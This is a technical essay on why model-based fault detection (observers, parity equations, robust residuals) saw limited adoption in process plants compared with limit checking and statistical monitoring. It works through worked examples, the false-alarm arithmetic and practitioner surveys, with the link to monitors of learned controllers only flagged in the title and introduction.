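# Why model-based fault detection saw limited industrial adoption, and what that predicts for monitors of learned controllers

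## Model-based detection and the simpler methods it competed with

Fault detection is the part of control engineering that deals with noticing when something in a running machine has broken or begun to drift. A fault is an unpermitted departure of a sensor, an actuator such as a valve, or another part of the system from its normal condition. In model-based fault detection, engineers write equations for how the healthy machine responds to its inputs. A computer solves these equations while the machine runs and raises an alarm when the measurements disagree with the predictions.

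Control theorists have developed a large body of theory on model-based fault detection since the early 1970s. Yet many reviewers report that process plants (refineries, chemical works, paper mills) mostly stayed with fixed alarm limits and statistics learned from their own records, while a few model-based detectors went into service in aircraft and elsewhere. The reasons matter now because engineers are training controllers by machine learning, and some propose to guard them with monitors of a closely related design. These monitors check during operation whether the machine still behaves as assumed in the controller's safety argument.

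### A heated tank

One small plant with invented numbers is enough to compare the methods. A tank holds 100 litres of water. An inlet valve lets in 10 litres a minute at 20 °C, and the same amount overflows. An electric heater warms the water, and a sensor measures its temperature. A controller adjusts the heater to hold the reading at 60 °C, which takes about 28 kW if the tank loses no heat through its walls.

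Suppose the valve sticks and passes only 8 litres a minute when it is still commanded to pass 10. Less cold water comes in, so the controller cuts the heater to about 22 kW and the temperature stays at 60 °C. Or suppose the sensor starts to read 2 °C too high. The controller cools the tank to 58 °C, and the reading goes back to 60. In both cases the operator's screen shows the correct temperature of 60 °C.

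### Limit checking

The oldest method is to set a high and a low limit on one variable, say 65 °C and 55 °C, and to sound an alarm when the reading leaves that range. This detects a burned-out heater quickly, because the tank cools below 55 °C in under a minute and a half. It misses the stuck valve and the biased sensor, because feedback control keeps the reading within the limits.

Limits on heater power would not help much either. If demand for hot water moves the flow between 7 and 13 litres a minute on an ordinary day, healthy power runs from about 20 to 36 kW, so 22 kW would not stand out. Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, calls limit checking simple and reliable but objects that it reacts only after a large sudden fault or a long gradual one. He lists early detection of small faults and detection inside closed control loops among the things better methods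 should add.

Whether limit checking has missed a fault here depends on the definition of a fault. *A review of process fault detection and diagnosis*, by Venkatasubramanian, Rengaswamy and colleagues, uses an older definition in which the fault is the symptom, meaning that an observed variable or a parameter calculated from the process has left its acceptable range. By that definition, if temperature is the only variable considered, the tank with the stuck valve has no fault yet. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), places the fault in the system itself, so the valve is faulty from the moment it sticks. The IFAC definition is better for comparing detectors, because the symptom definition comes close to making limit checking correct by definition.

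### Multivariate statistical monitoring

The stuck valve can be detected by looking at heater power and flow rate together, since 22 kW is normal at 8 litres a minute but abnormal at 10. Multivariate statistical monitoring learns the normal correlations among many variables from plant records and raises an alarm when new data break them. The method is appealing because a large plant has so many variables to monitor. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues cite a figure of up to 1,500, observed every few seconds.

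The usual tool is principal component analysis. An engineer collects records from a period of normal operation and scales each variable (subtract its mean, divide by its standard deviation). The analysis then finds the directions along which the variables move together, in order of how much variation each direction accounts for. The engineer keeps the first k directions and treats the rest as noise. Any new set of m scaled measurements x then splits into two parts:

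x = t₁p₁ + t₂p₂ + … + t_k p_k + e

The vectors p are the directions, the scores t are the distances along them, and e is whatever the k directions cannot reproduce. Two numbers summarise the result:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + t_k²/λ_k

SPE = e₁² + e₂² + … + e_m²

Hotelling's T² measures how far the plant has moved within its normal pattern, and the squared prediction error (SPE) measures how far it has moved away from that pattern. In T², λ₁ to λ_k are the variances of the scores in the normal records. In *Experiences with Industrial Applications of Projection Methods for Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, Kourti, Lee and MacGregor (1996) fit the model only to records from periods when the plant ran acceptably and made good product, and set the alarm limits from the spread of the two statistics in those records.

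Suppose an engineer records the tank's valve command, heater power and temperature, and keeps two components. Command and power correlate at 0.98, temperature varies independently of both, and the flow has a standard deviation of 1 litre a minute. The SPE then averages 0.02 when the tank is working normally. When the valve sticks, heater power is two standard deviations below its mean while the command is at its mean. T² is about 1, which is within its normal range, but the SPE is 2, a hundred times its usual value. The leftover vector e has equal and opposite entries for the valve and the heater, so the engineer knows to check those two but can't tell from e which is at fault.

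The biased sensor is harder to detect because heater power drops by only half a standard deviation, and the SPE reaches 0.125, just under a 99 per cent limit of about 0.13. A very busy hour, with 14 litres a minute and 39 kW, causes a false alarm, with a T² of about 16 against a limit of about 9.

### An observer

The model-based method starts with a dynamic model of the tank, derived from physics. Each minute, fresh water at 20 °C displaces about a tenth of the tank's contents, so a temperature deviation left alone shrinks by about 9.5 per cent a minute. An extra kilowatt of heating raises the temperature by about 0.14 °C over that minute, and an extra litre a minute of cold water lowers it by about 0.38 °C.

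An observer is an algorithm that runs such a model alongside the plant and corrects it with measurements, so as to estimate the plant's internal state. In its standard linear form:

x̂(t+1) = A x̂(t) + B u(t) + L(y(t) − C x̂(t))

r(t) = y(t) − C x̂(t)

Here x̂ is the estimated state, which for the tank is a single number, the deviation from 60 °C. The inputs u are the commands to the valve and heater, also written as deviations from their usual values, and y is the measurement. A describes how the state evolves on its own (0.905 for the tank), B how the commands affect it (−0.38 and 0.14), and C how the measurement depends on it (1). The designer chooses the gain L, which sets how strongly each measurement corrects the estimate. The residual r is the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicts, and it is near zero when the model fits and nothing is broken.

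With L at 0.1, a stuck valve leaves a residual of 3.9 °C for as long as it stays stuck. At 22 kW and an assumed flow of 10 litres a minute, the model alone would settle near 52 °C, but the sensor reads 60 °C and the correction term pulls the estimate up to about 56 °C. The biased sensor produces a residual of 2 °C at once, which fades to just under 1 °C as the observer absorbs part of the error into its estimate. A gain of 0.3 would cut the two lasting residuals to about 1.9 °C and 0.5 °C, so choosing the gain already means deciding which faults matter.

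The two other main ways to use a dynamic model are parity equations and parameter estimation. Parity equations test the model's input–output relations directly on a short window of recent data, without a running estimate of the state. Parameter estimation refits the model's physical coefficients, such as the flow per unit of valve opening, and treats a change in one of them as a symptom of a fault. The choice between parity equations and observers matters less than one would expect from their separate literatures. Isermann finds that parity equations are simpler to design and give roughly the same results, and *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues, 2026) cites a classical proof that a parity design is equivalent to one particular kind of observer. Parameter estimation differs more from the other two. It suits faults that alter the process itself, and it usually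 needs inputs that keep changing, which a plant in steady production may not provide.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Real residuals are never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and every model is somewhat wrong, so the detector raises an alarm only when a residual or statistic exceeds a threshold. In Sheikhi and colleagues' notation, the alarm condition is J(r) > J_th, where J reduces the residual to one number (such as its absolute value or its average over several minutes) and J_th is the threshold. With a threshold of 1 °C on the tank's residual, the stuck valve sets off an alarm that persists. The biased sensor also sets off an alarm, but it clears by itself after about 17 minutes even though the sensor is still wrong.

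A false alarm is an alarm raised when no fault is present, like the one from the busy hour. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but missed or late detections more common. *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, a 1975 progress report to NASA by Bueno, Chow and colleagues, defines the probability that the test statistic exceeds the threshold when there is a failure and the probability that it does so when there is none. In the report's simulations of an F-8 aircraft, higher thresholds removed many false alarms with only a small delay when failures were moderate or large, but for small failures the threshold had to be chosen carefully.

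They also report that false alarms in simulation ran above the computed probability. They note that the calculation treats each instant separately, whereas a detector runs continuously and its successive values are correlated. Even without that correlation, small probabilities add up over many checks, so a 99 per cent limit checked once a minute gives about 14 false alarms a day on a healthy tank.

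### What each method needs, and from whom

| Method | What it needs | Who has to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit checking | A high and a low value for each variable | The process engineer or the equipment maker |
| Multivariate statistical monitoring | Records of normal operation, a choice of variables, alarm limits | The plant's data system, plus someone who knows which periods were normal |
| Observer or parity equations | A dynamic model with known coefficients, a gain or filter design, a threshold | A control engineer with knowledge of the process, or with permission to run tests on it |
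| Parameter estimation | The form of the model, inputs that vary, normal ranges for the coefficients | The same control engineer, and operators who will tolerate the variation |

Statistical monitoring takes more work than its row in the table suggests. In one case that Kourti and colleagues describe, a polymer maker supplied 35 variables for each batch, and the analysts kept 11 after discussion with the plant's engineers. They also had to remove an unusual batch before they could use the rest to represent normal operation. Still, the company already had the raw data on its computers, and nobody had to write an equation for the reactor.

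Model-based detection needs a dynamic model of the process. Venkatasubramanian's *Abnormal Events Management in Complex Process Plants* lists the lack of adequate models, and the effort and expertise needed to build and maintain a diagnostic system, among the practical obstacles. If someone fits a larger heater to the tank, the temperature limits can stay as they are, but the observer's B matrix is no longer correct. The statistical model also goes out of date, but its owner can refit it once new records of normal operation have accumulated.

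### Where "model-based" ends

The squared prediction error is itself a residual. The vector e is the difference between the sensor readings and a fitted model's reconstruction of them from the retained components, and summing its squared entries is one choice of J. T² also has a counterpart in model-based detection. Alan Willsky of MIT applies the same formula to a different vector in a lecture printed in *Fault Tolerance Design and Redundancy Management Techniques* (1980), published by AGARD, NATO's aerospace research advisory group. He judges how well a model fits by squaring its prediction errors and dividing by the variance the model predicts for them.

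Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, state that all failure detection methods rely, explicitly or not, on relations among the measured variables. The methods also cannot be cleanly divided by where these relations come from. Venkatasubramanian allows the model behind a residual to be derived from first principles or fitted to data as a black box. Kourti and colleagues add time-lagged measurements to their data matrix when dynamics matter, as well as quantities calculated from mass and energy balances, so their "statistical" model contains some dynamics and some physics. Sheikhi and colleagues nonetheless classify principal component analysis as "model-free".

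Plants may define "model-based" differently, so a survey that asks whether they use model-based methods may collect answers to different questions. Under a workable definition, a detector is model-based if it computes residuals from an explicit dynamic model, using an observer, parity equations or parameter estimation. The model's coefficients can come from a textbook or from a fit to data. Principal component analysis of plant records is a statistical method under this definition, though versions that include lagged measurements are close to the border.

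### From Beard's thesis to the 1990s

Observer-based fault detection came out of aerospace. Beard's NASA-supported MIT doctoral thesis, *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization* (1971), began from the problem that standby components are wasteful because they sit idle until something breaks, and even then the system must find out what broke. Beard wanted a control system that could identify the failed part and reorganise itself around the parts still working.

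Beard's detection filter also addresses a weakness of the tank example, where a stuck valve and a sensor that reads high look alike because both raise the single residual. With enough sensors to determine the whole state, the residual is a vector with a direction. Beard chose the gain so that the estimation error obeys dε/dt = −σε, with σ positive, so errors decay at the same rate in every direction. If actuator i fails, the equation gains a term equal to b_i, its column of the matrix B, times an unknown function of time. Nothing in the equation rotates the error, so after the initial transient it points along b_i, however the actuator fails. Its direction identifies the actuator, and its size carries information about the failure. A failed sensor only confines the error to a plane. A single filter can do less when the sensors do not determine the whole state, and much of the thesis is about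 these limits.

In the same year, Raman Mehra and John Peschon published "An innovations approach to fault detection and diagnosis in dynamic systems", which uses the Kalman filter, an observer whose gain comes from the statistics of the noise. When the model is right, the filter's prediction errors (its innovations) are random, average zero and have a known spread, so a departure from any of these properties is evidence of a fault. Most later work builds on either Beard's geometric approach or this statistical one. Jones's MIT thesis, *Failure detection in linear systems* (1973), extended Beard's theory to systems with noise and sampled data. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (Willsky, 1975) covers filters built to be sensitive to particular failures, tests on innovations, and models in which the system jumps between states, and discusses how much performance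 each gains for its added complexity.

Aircraft designers already relied on hardware redundancy, which compares duplicate sensors, actuators or computers, but the duplicates added cost and weight. The introduction to the AGARD lectures presents analytical methods as a way to replace some of that hardware, and describes them as being in development and flight test in 1980.

During the 1980s theorists worked out parity equations, banks of observers that each leave out a different sensor, and designs that tolerate some error in the model. Kourti and colleagues trace the basic methods for statistical monitoring of whole plants to papers from 1989 to 1991, and their extension to batch processes to 1994. Model-based detection therefore had a lead of nearly twenty years, so a late start does not explain its limited adoption in process plants. By 1997, when Isermann and Ballé published the IFAC vocabulary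 in a review of trends in applications, the field had an agreed terminology and a set of designs whose equivalences were largely known.

### What counts as adoption

In this literature, "application" can mean a laboratory experiment. Isermann, for example, describes as an application a detector for the motors that drive a passenger aircraft's cabin-pressure valve. The detector was tested in a laboratory, where a lever with a spring stood in for the valve's flap and the researchers introduced the faults themselves. This experiment is not evidence that an airline uses the detector on its aircraft.

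Advocates of statistical methods count industrial applications just as generously. Kourti and colleagues write of "rapid acceptance and utilization by industry" and mention experience with more than 30 industrial processes. Their two worked examples are both analyses of stored records. One uses daily averages of 447 variables over 498 days to find out why a separation plant had sometimes made impure product. The other is the polymer case, where the analysis found after the event that an operator had typed the wrong set point for an ingredient's flow in the odd batch. They add that on-line use would have caught the mistake at once, which is probably true but implies that the method was not on line. They mention routine use only in one sentence near the end, which says that several unnamed companies had started to use the methods at production scale.

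Adoption in the strict sense means use in routine service, with people or machines acting on the alarms. This excludes simulations, studies of recorded data, trials in which only the researchers see the alarms, and alarms that operators have switched off. A detector that automatically shuts down a faulty motor and starts its standby counts if it does so in ordinary operation. The same test applies to limit checking, statistical monitoring and observers, and it rules out a large share of the applications described as industrial in papers on all three.

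## What the mathematics says about model error and false alarms

A residual responds to errors in the model as well as to faults, and theorists have long suspected that this keeps their detectors from being used in practice. Chen (1995), in *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, writes that a lack of robustness had hindered the application of Beard's detection filters. Chen calls a detector robust if its residual responds only to faults, even when the model and the machine differ, which a few lines of algebra show is hard to achieve.

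### A 5 per cent error in one coefficient

Take a plant with one input u and one state x, which a sensor reads directly once a minute:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1u(t)

The engineer's model uses the correct value of 0.9, but its input coefficient is 0.095, which is 5 per cent too low. If u stays at 100, the plant settles at 100, while the model settles at 95 when it runs open loop (without correction from the sensor). The healthy plant therefore has a residual of 5. If the model were perfect but the sensor read 3 too high, the residual would be 3. The harmless modelling error therefore produces a larger residual than the sensor fault.

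In the simplest observer-based detector the gain L is the only design parameter, as *Credible Autocoding of Fault Detection Observers* (2013) points out, so the obvious hope is that a better L will help. With the 5 per cent error and a sensor bias b, the observer's residual settles at

r = 0.1/(0.1 + L) × (0.05u + b)

With L at 0.4, the fraction is 0.2, and the two residuals shrink from 5 and 3 to 1.0 and 0.6. L appears only in the fraction, so any gain scales both residuals equally, and tuning cannot separate this fault from this mismatch in steady state. The fault and the mismatch can also offset each other. If the sensor reads 3 too low, the open-loop residual is 5 − 3 = 2, so the faulty plant looks healthier than the sound one, whose residual is 5.

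A sudden fault is easier to detect. As with the heated tank's biased sensor, the bias first adds its full size to the residual and then its effect fades, here from 3 to 0.6 with L at 0.4. A threshold just above 1.0 would catch this jump, though only for a minute if model error partly offsets it. But a bias that grows by 0.01 a minute takes five hours to reach 3 and never adds much more than 0.6 to the residual. Model error therefore best hides slow, small faults, which limit checking also misses.

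An engineer who sees a steady residual of 5 will correct the model's coefficient to 0.1, which works until the plant's own coefficient drifts. Whether a drift is a fault is partly a matter of judgement. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues count heat exchanger fouling among the malfunctions a detector should find, yet a plant can run for months with some fouling without anyone calling it broken.

### One threshold at several operating points

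The healthy residual in the example is 0.05u, so it grows with the input, while the effect of the sensor bias stays the same. The open-loop residuals are:

| Input u | Healthy | Sensor reads 3 high | Sensor reads 3 low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| 100 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 200 | 10 | 13 | 7 |

An engineer who sets up the detector at u = 100 might choose a threshold of 6. That threshold would give a permanent false alarm at u = 200 and miss the bias in both directions at u = 40, where a threshold of 2.5 would catch the high reading. Chen concludes that in large manoeuvres there may be no fixed threshold with tolerable rates of false and missed alarms.

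Khorasgani, Jung and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Residual Selection for Fault Detection*, find the same pattern in a system with two states. One of their residuals has a constant sensitivity of 1 to an actuator fault, but its sensitivity to the uncertain parameters is proportional to a state variable and to an input. They define a detectability ratio as the effect of the smallest fault of interest divided by the sum of that effect and the largest effects of the uncertainties. In the one-state plant, the gain L cancels out of this ratio. For a bias of 3, the ratio is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6 at an input of 40 and 3/(3 + 5) = 0.375 at an input of 100.

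### Decoupling a disturbance

A more ambitious remedy is to treat the model error as an unknown disturbance and to build a residual that the disturbance cannot affect. The plant becomes

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Ed(t) + Fp(t)

where d is the disturbance, p stands for the faults, and the columns of E and F are the directions in which they push the state. The observer estimates Tx, a set of combinations of the state variables, instead of x itself. In the derivation that Venkatasubramanian and colleagues give, the disturbance enters the estimation error only through the product TE, and the faults enter through TF. If the designer chooses T so that TE = 0, the disturbance drops out of the residual however large it is. The designer has to know its direction but not its size.

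An oven with three zones, each with its own heater and temperature sensor, shows what a detector can miss when it is designed to ignore a disturbance. If a draught cools zones 1 and 2 equally, then E = (1, 1, 0). The draught does not affect two independent combinations of the temperatures: zone 1 minus zone 2, and zone 3 alone. A detector built on these two cannot distinguish heater 1 running too hot from heater 2 running too cold, because both raise the difference. If heaters 1 and 2 share a fuse and it blows, the two zones lose heat equally and the residual stays at zero.

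A second draught, which cools zones 2 and 3 equally, leaves only one combination that neither draught affects, zone 1 minus zone 2 plus zone 3. The detector can still show that one heater has failed, but not which one. A third independent disturbance leaves no usable combination. In the one-state plant a single disturbance is enough to do this, because T is a single number and TE = 0 forces it to be zero.

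Chen's general limit for exact decoupling is that there must be fewer independent disturbances than state variables, and no more than there are independent measurements. He says that a matrix E derived directly from what engineers know about the uncertainty usually contains too many disturbances, so he replaces it with the closest matrix that meets the limit, which makes the decoupling only approximate.

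Others look for the best compromise from the start. Lou and colleagues consider a model whose parameters may take any of several values, and show that in general no parity check is exact for all of them. Suppose one sensor should read *a* times another, where *a* is between 0.9 and 1.1. The sensible check is roughly the difference between the two readings, which is wrong by up to a tenth of the second sensor's reading. Their method finds such checks for larger systems and ranks them from most to least robust.

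The benefit of a robust design depends on the machine. Frisk and Nielsen (1999), in *Robust Residual Generation for Diagnosis Including a Reference Model for Residual Behavior*, observe that with an uncertain model, exact decoupling usually removes some or all of the sensitivity to faults. They designed three detectors for a simulated servo motor with uncertain inertia and friction, and scaled them to respond equally strongly to constant faults. They then measured the worst-case leakage of the control signal into the healthy residual, which was 0.6 for an ordinary design and 0.5 for their best robust one. A robust design with a badly chosen target scored 0.55 and did worse than the ordinary design at high frequencies. The best design's reduction of a sixth is useful, but it would not be enough for a detector whose healthy residual is larger than the effect of a fault.

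### Errors that multiply

Decoupling relies on writing the model error as a term Ed added to the equation. Noise and draughts fit this form well. Errors in the coefficients are multiplicative because they multiply the state or the input. In Venkatasubramanian and colleagues' formulation, an additive term is a known matrix times an unknown function of time, while in a multiplicative term the function is known and the matrix is unknown.

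The 5 per cent error can be written in the additive form by setting d(t) = 0.005u(t), but this form ignores that d depends on u. If the input can reach 200, the designer knows only that d never exceeds 1 and the open-loop residual never exceeds 10. A threshold based on this bound must stay at 10 all the time, even when the input is 40 and the actual mismatch leaves a residual of 2.

Errors in the coefficient of the state have a larger effect for their size. If the model uses 0.9 and the plant's true coefficient is 0.91, an error of about 1 per cent, the plant settles at 111 instead of 100 and the open-loop residual is 11. The residual is this large because the steady level depends on the difference between the coefficient and 1, and an error of 0.01 is a tenth of that difference. Even a carefully built model can have such errors. In the heated tank of the earlier example, the corresponding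 coefficient is 0.93 at a flow of 7 litres a minute and 0.88 at 13 litres, so a model with a fixed coefficient goes wrong every day as demand for hot water changes.

Chen's conversion of parameter errors into disturbances adds columns to E for each uncertain parameter, which soon uses up the available freedom, as happened in the oven example. He also notes that disturbances in the strict sense account for only a small percentage of the uncertainty in most real problems, and that decoupling had not been fully shown to be effective there. Venkatasubramanian calls the poor treatment of multiplicative errors a general limitation of all the model-based methods developed by the early 2000s. *An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems* (Ding, Li and Liu, 2022) still lists, after fifty years of research, the efficient detection of faults in a plant's parameters as an open problem,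 especially when the model is uncertain or the plant is inside a feedback loop.

When a fault is a change in a coefficient, a 5 per cent fault and a 5 per cent modelling error produce exactly the same data. Telling them apart requires further knowledge, such as how accurate the model was when it was new.

### Counting false alarms

Even a perfect model leaves noise in the residuals. Suppose a plant computes 200 residuals once a minute, all independent and Gaussian with a mean of zero. If an alarm sounds when a residual is more than three standard deviations from zero in either direction, each check has a 0.27 per cent chance of a false alarm. With 288,000 checks a day, the plant gets about 778 false alarms a day, or about one every two minutes. That is well above the rate that alarm guidelines recommend for an operator.

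The thresholds have to rise to 4.06 sigma to cut false alarms to about 14 a day, the number that the heated tank produced on its own with a 99 per cent limit. At exactly four sigma there are 18. A large fault of five sigma still sets off an alarm within a minute or two, but the average wait for a fault of two sigma rises from about 6 minutes to about 50.

Other detection methods can have the same problem. Limits on 200 raw measurements would produce the same 778 alarms if an engineer set them at three sigma, though engineers can set them much wider. Principal component analysis gives fewer false alarms, about 29 a day at a 99 per cent limit, because it reduces all the variables to two statistics. But the designer of an observer can also reduce the number of tests by adding up the squares of many residuals and testing the total.

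The average of 778 holds whether or not the residuals are independent, because expected counts add up either way. But assuming independence hides how the alarms cluster. An observer's estimation error persists from one minute to the next, and residuals that share a sensor or a flow move together, so one disturbance can set off dozens of alarms at once, followed by a quiet day. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues note that correlation complicates the design of the tests, and they cite work from 1996 that derived the probability distributions of correlated residuals and of their moving averages. Someone with enough time could therefore work out this part of the problem.

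Model error distorts the calculation more, because it shifts many residuals away from zero together and keeps them there. If every residual shifts by one sigma, false alarms at a threshold of 4.06 sigma rise from 14 a day to about 320. Even without a shift, noise with the same variance but fatter tails (a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom) gives nearly 1,000 a day at that threshold. A false-alarm rate computed far out in the tail of a Gaussian is therefore of little use until someone has compared it with plant records.

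### What a known error bound makes possible

Theorists can answer much of this if someone can bound the model error. The simplest answer is an adaptive threshold. If the engineer knows a bound on the error that holds at every frequency, the computer can pass the input through the same filter that shapes the residual, multiply by the bound, and use the result as the threshold. Model error within the bound then never causes a false alarm. Chen derives this threshold in three lines. In the one-state plant with a 5 per cent bound, the open-loop threshold settles at 0.05u, which is 2 at an input of 40 and 10 at 200.

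Model mismatch can still hide faults. At an input of 100, the threshold is 5 and model error can cancel up to 5 of the bias, so only a bias above 10 is certain to raise an alarm. A bias of 3 is certain to raise one only when the input is below 30. Khorasgani and colleagues treat a fault as reliably detectable when its detectability ratio exceeds 0.5, which means its effect is larger than that of the uncertainties. This criterion is too weak if the threshold must also exclude false alarms, because the fault then needs twice the effect of the uncertainties, a ratio of two thirds.

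Chen himself says that adaptive thresholds are not really a robust method, because they leave the residual unchanged. *Effect of model uncertainty on failure detection* (Emami-Naeini, Akhter and Rock, 1988) had earlier made the limitation explicit. Its "threshold selector" is an inequality whose solution gives the set of sensor failures that a detector can find with a given model error.

A larger control input can make a fault easier or harder to detect. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration for a class of nonlinear large-scale constrained systems* (2014) compares how fast the detection threshold and the effect of the fault grow with the input. The effect of a sensor bias does not grow, so a larger input makes the bias harder to detect. When an actuator has lost 20 per cent of its effect, an input of 100 gives a residual of about 20 against a threshold of 5, and the gap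 widens as the input rises.

Set-based methods use the bounds more directly. The observer computes the range of values a healthy plant could produce and raises an alarm when the measurement falls outside it. With an input coefficient between 0.095 and 0.105, the range is 95 to 105 at an input of 100, so a biased reading of 103 raises no alarm. At an input of 20 the range is 19 to 21, so a biased reading of 23 is detected. Computing these ranges used to be slow because the computer had to search the possible parameter values piece by piece at every time step. *Adaptive Set Observers Design for Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems* (2010) describes an observer that avoids the search. It needs 150 variables for ten states and five uncertain parameters, so computing power is no longer much of an obstacle.

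Two other remedies change the signals the detector uses. Khorasgani and colleagues compute the detectability ratio of several residuals while the system runs and switch to whichever is best in the current operating region. *The Design of Auxiliary Signals for Robust Active Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* adds small test signals to the input, because observation alone may never rule out either the healthy model or the failed one. In the one-state plant, lowering the input from 100 to 60 reduces the mismatch residual from 5 to 3 but leaves the sensor bias at 3, so whether the residual falls shows which of the two is present. Operators have to accept the resulting change in production.

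Ding and colleagues go further and set the threshold from the measured data, again for bounded uncertainty. They report better detection than standard observers with similar computation, and illustrate some of their methods on a laboratory three-tank system.

### What it costs to know the bound

The bound has to be tight as well as true. To detect a bias of 3 with certainty at an input of 100, the engineer has to know the one-state plant's gain to within 1.5 per cent. Suppose the engineer measures the gain by raising the input by 10 and comparing the average sensor reading before and after, and each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Estimating the gain to within 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 200 readings before the step and 200 after, or nearly seven hours. If the plant manager allows only half the step, it takes about 27 hours. These figures assume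 that nothing else disturbs the plant during the test, and the result applies only to one operating point and the plant's present condition.

According to Chen, the best basis for fault detection is a detailed model derived from physical laws, but building one takes a lot of work and is sometimes impossible. Fitting a model to plant data takes less work, but detection suffers if the fit is poor. Citing a 1994 paper by Gertler and Costin, he notes that most of the time spent developing a diagnosis scheme goes into understanding the process. Chemical processes are also essentially nonlinear, which Venkatasubramanian gives as one reason observers for them are hard to design.

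Information about the error is even scarcer than information about the plant. The matrix E is normally unknown when the uncertainty comes from modelling errors, and Chen says that this obstructed the use of decoupling in real industrial systems. His thesis proposes ways to estimate E and tests them on a simulated jet engine. One of them uses an extra observer to reconstruct the disturbance from input and output data, but it needs as many independent measurements as there are state variables. An aircraft engine may have that many sensors, but a distillation column probably doesn't, because the composition on every tray is a state.

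Some designers don't use a true bound. *Linear Optimization of Parameters in Dynamic Threshold Generators* replaces the unknown limits with adjustable parameters, which an algorithm chooses so that the threshold stays above the residual when there is no fault. The paper applies this to sensor faults in a jet engine. The method is practical, but it guarantees this only for the fault-free behaviour used in tuning. If that behaviour comes from plant records, the method needs representative records of normal operation, as statistical monitoring does, and the engineer must also supply a dynamic model.

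### From the algebra to industrial choices

Under the algebra's assumptions, no gain can distinguish a steady sensor bias from a steady input error in the one-state plant. The data cannot support a vendor's promise to detect small faults early at a constant operating point using only an uncertain model and the existing sensors.

Only data from real plants can show how often they are in that position. The 5 per cent error and the bias of 3 are invented, and with an error of 0.5 per cent the same equations would favour observers. The equations also leave out the consequences of a false alarm. *On Threshold Optimization in Fault Tolerant Systems* (Gustafsson, Åslund and colleagues, 2008) considers a system that switches to a backup when the detector raises an alarm. The system fails if the detector misses a fault, or if the detector raises an alarm and the backup then breaks down. The best threshold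 therefore depends on how reliable the backup is, and two companies with identical machines and residuals could reasonably choose different thresholds.

The mathematics leads to an expectation that industrial evidence could contradict. Model-based detectors should perform best where the physics is well known and does not change, the inputs vary, and the faults that matter are large compared with the model error. They should perform poorly in plants that run steadily for months while their coefficients drift. Finding few observers in refineries would fit this expectation, but a lack of time to write models would explain it equally well.

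## What practitioner surveys and literature reviews report

The belief that process plants seldom adopted model-based fault detection rests on opinion polls, a questionnaire to Japanese companies, an investigation that found a single system in workplace use, and the judgement of reviewers who worked mostly from published papers. Most of these sources agree, but only a small part of the evidence concerns what plants actually run. None of the main surveys of control practice counted the observers in use at refineries.

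### The IFAC committee's ratings

In March 2019 IFAC published a survey in which members of its Industry Committee rated the impact of control technologies. IFAC had set up the committee to involve more practitioners in its work. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) dates the survey to March 2018 and reports that 66 of the 77 members answered. For each technology, members could rate the impact as none, low, medium or one of two grades of "high", depending on whether it was felt in one sector or several. They also gave their best guess about the future.

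| Technology | Low or no impact now | High impact now | High impact in future | Change in high ratings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 0% | 91% | 78% | −13 |
| System identification | 5% | 65% | 72% | +7 |
| Estimation and filtering | 11% | 64% | 63% | −1 |
| Model-predictive control | 11% | 62% | 85% | +23 |
| Process data analytics | 15% | 51% | 70% | +19 |
| Fault detection and identification | 17% | 48% | 78% | +30 |
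| Robust control | 35% | 26% | 42% | +16 |
| Adaptive control | 38% | 18% | 44% | +26 |

PID control is the standard feedback method for a single variable, and the committee included it in the list for calibration. System identification fits dynamic models to data. Model-predictive control uses such a model to plan control moves for many variables in advance.

Fault detection ranked sixth of the 16 items on the full list. If all 66 members rated it, about 32 chose one of the two "high" answers, 23 chose "medium", and 11 chose "low" or "none". It trailed process data analytics by about two people and model-predictive control by about nine. Nothing in this table suggests that fault detection had an adoption problem. Estimation and filtering, which includes observers and Kalman filters, ranked even higher, so the members evidently thought industry had some use for observers.

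### Which detectors, and in which industry

The committee's survey listed fault detection as a single item, so a member thinking of statistical monitoring and a member thinking of a Kalman filter rated the same item. The survey included a glossary, but definitions can't be used to divide the resulting percentage by method. Members probably didn't count ordinary alarm limits, since almost every plant uses them and they would have earned a rating closer to PID's 91 per cent. Even so, the 48 per cent for fault detection combines observers, statistical methods, expert systems and neural networks.

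The mix of industries is just as much of a problem. Of the 66 respondents, 34 had experience in the process industries, 14 in aerospace and 10 in the car industry, with some overlap. Since 32 respondents rated fault detection high and 32 had no process experience, the number of process engineers who rated it high could be anywhere from 0 to 32 of the 34.

Samad and colleagues break down ratings by sector experience for four technologies, but fault detection is not one of them. Opinions on these technologies differed a lot between sectors. For example, robust control, which designs controllers to tolerate errors in the model, got a high rating from 26 per cent of all respondents, 36 per cent of those with aerospace experience and 9 per cent of those with process experience.

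Impact also differs from adoption. A technology that matters greatly in one sector can be rated "high" even if no other sector uses it. Model-predictive control shows how loosely the ratings follow actual use. A 2003 review that Samad and colleagues cite had counted several thousand applications of it, most of them in refining, petrochemicals and chemicals. Fifteen years later, 11 per cent of the committee, or about seven members, still rated its impact as low or none, as did 9 per cent of the members with process experience. Samad and colleagues attribute this to a lack of awareness. If committee members could overlook the most successful advanced method in process control, the ratings for less visible methods warrant wide margins of error.

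The poll had a response rate of 86 per cent, so it is a good record of the committee's views, but the committee is not a sample of plants. *IFAC Industry Committee* (Samad, 2018), a set of slides for IFAC's governing council, lists 36 members from industry, 37 from academia, two from government and two retired. IFAC adds that the vast majority work in industry or have spent most of their careers there. In a partial review of the answers, Samad saw no significant difference between people with industrial and academic experience, so the large academic share is less of a concern. But people who volunteer for a committee on control technology probably know more about advanced methods, and like them better, than the average plant engineer does.
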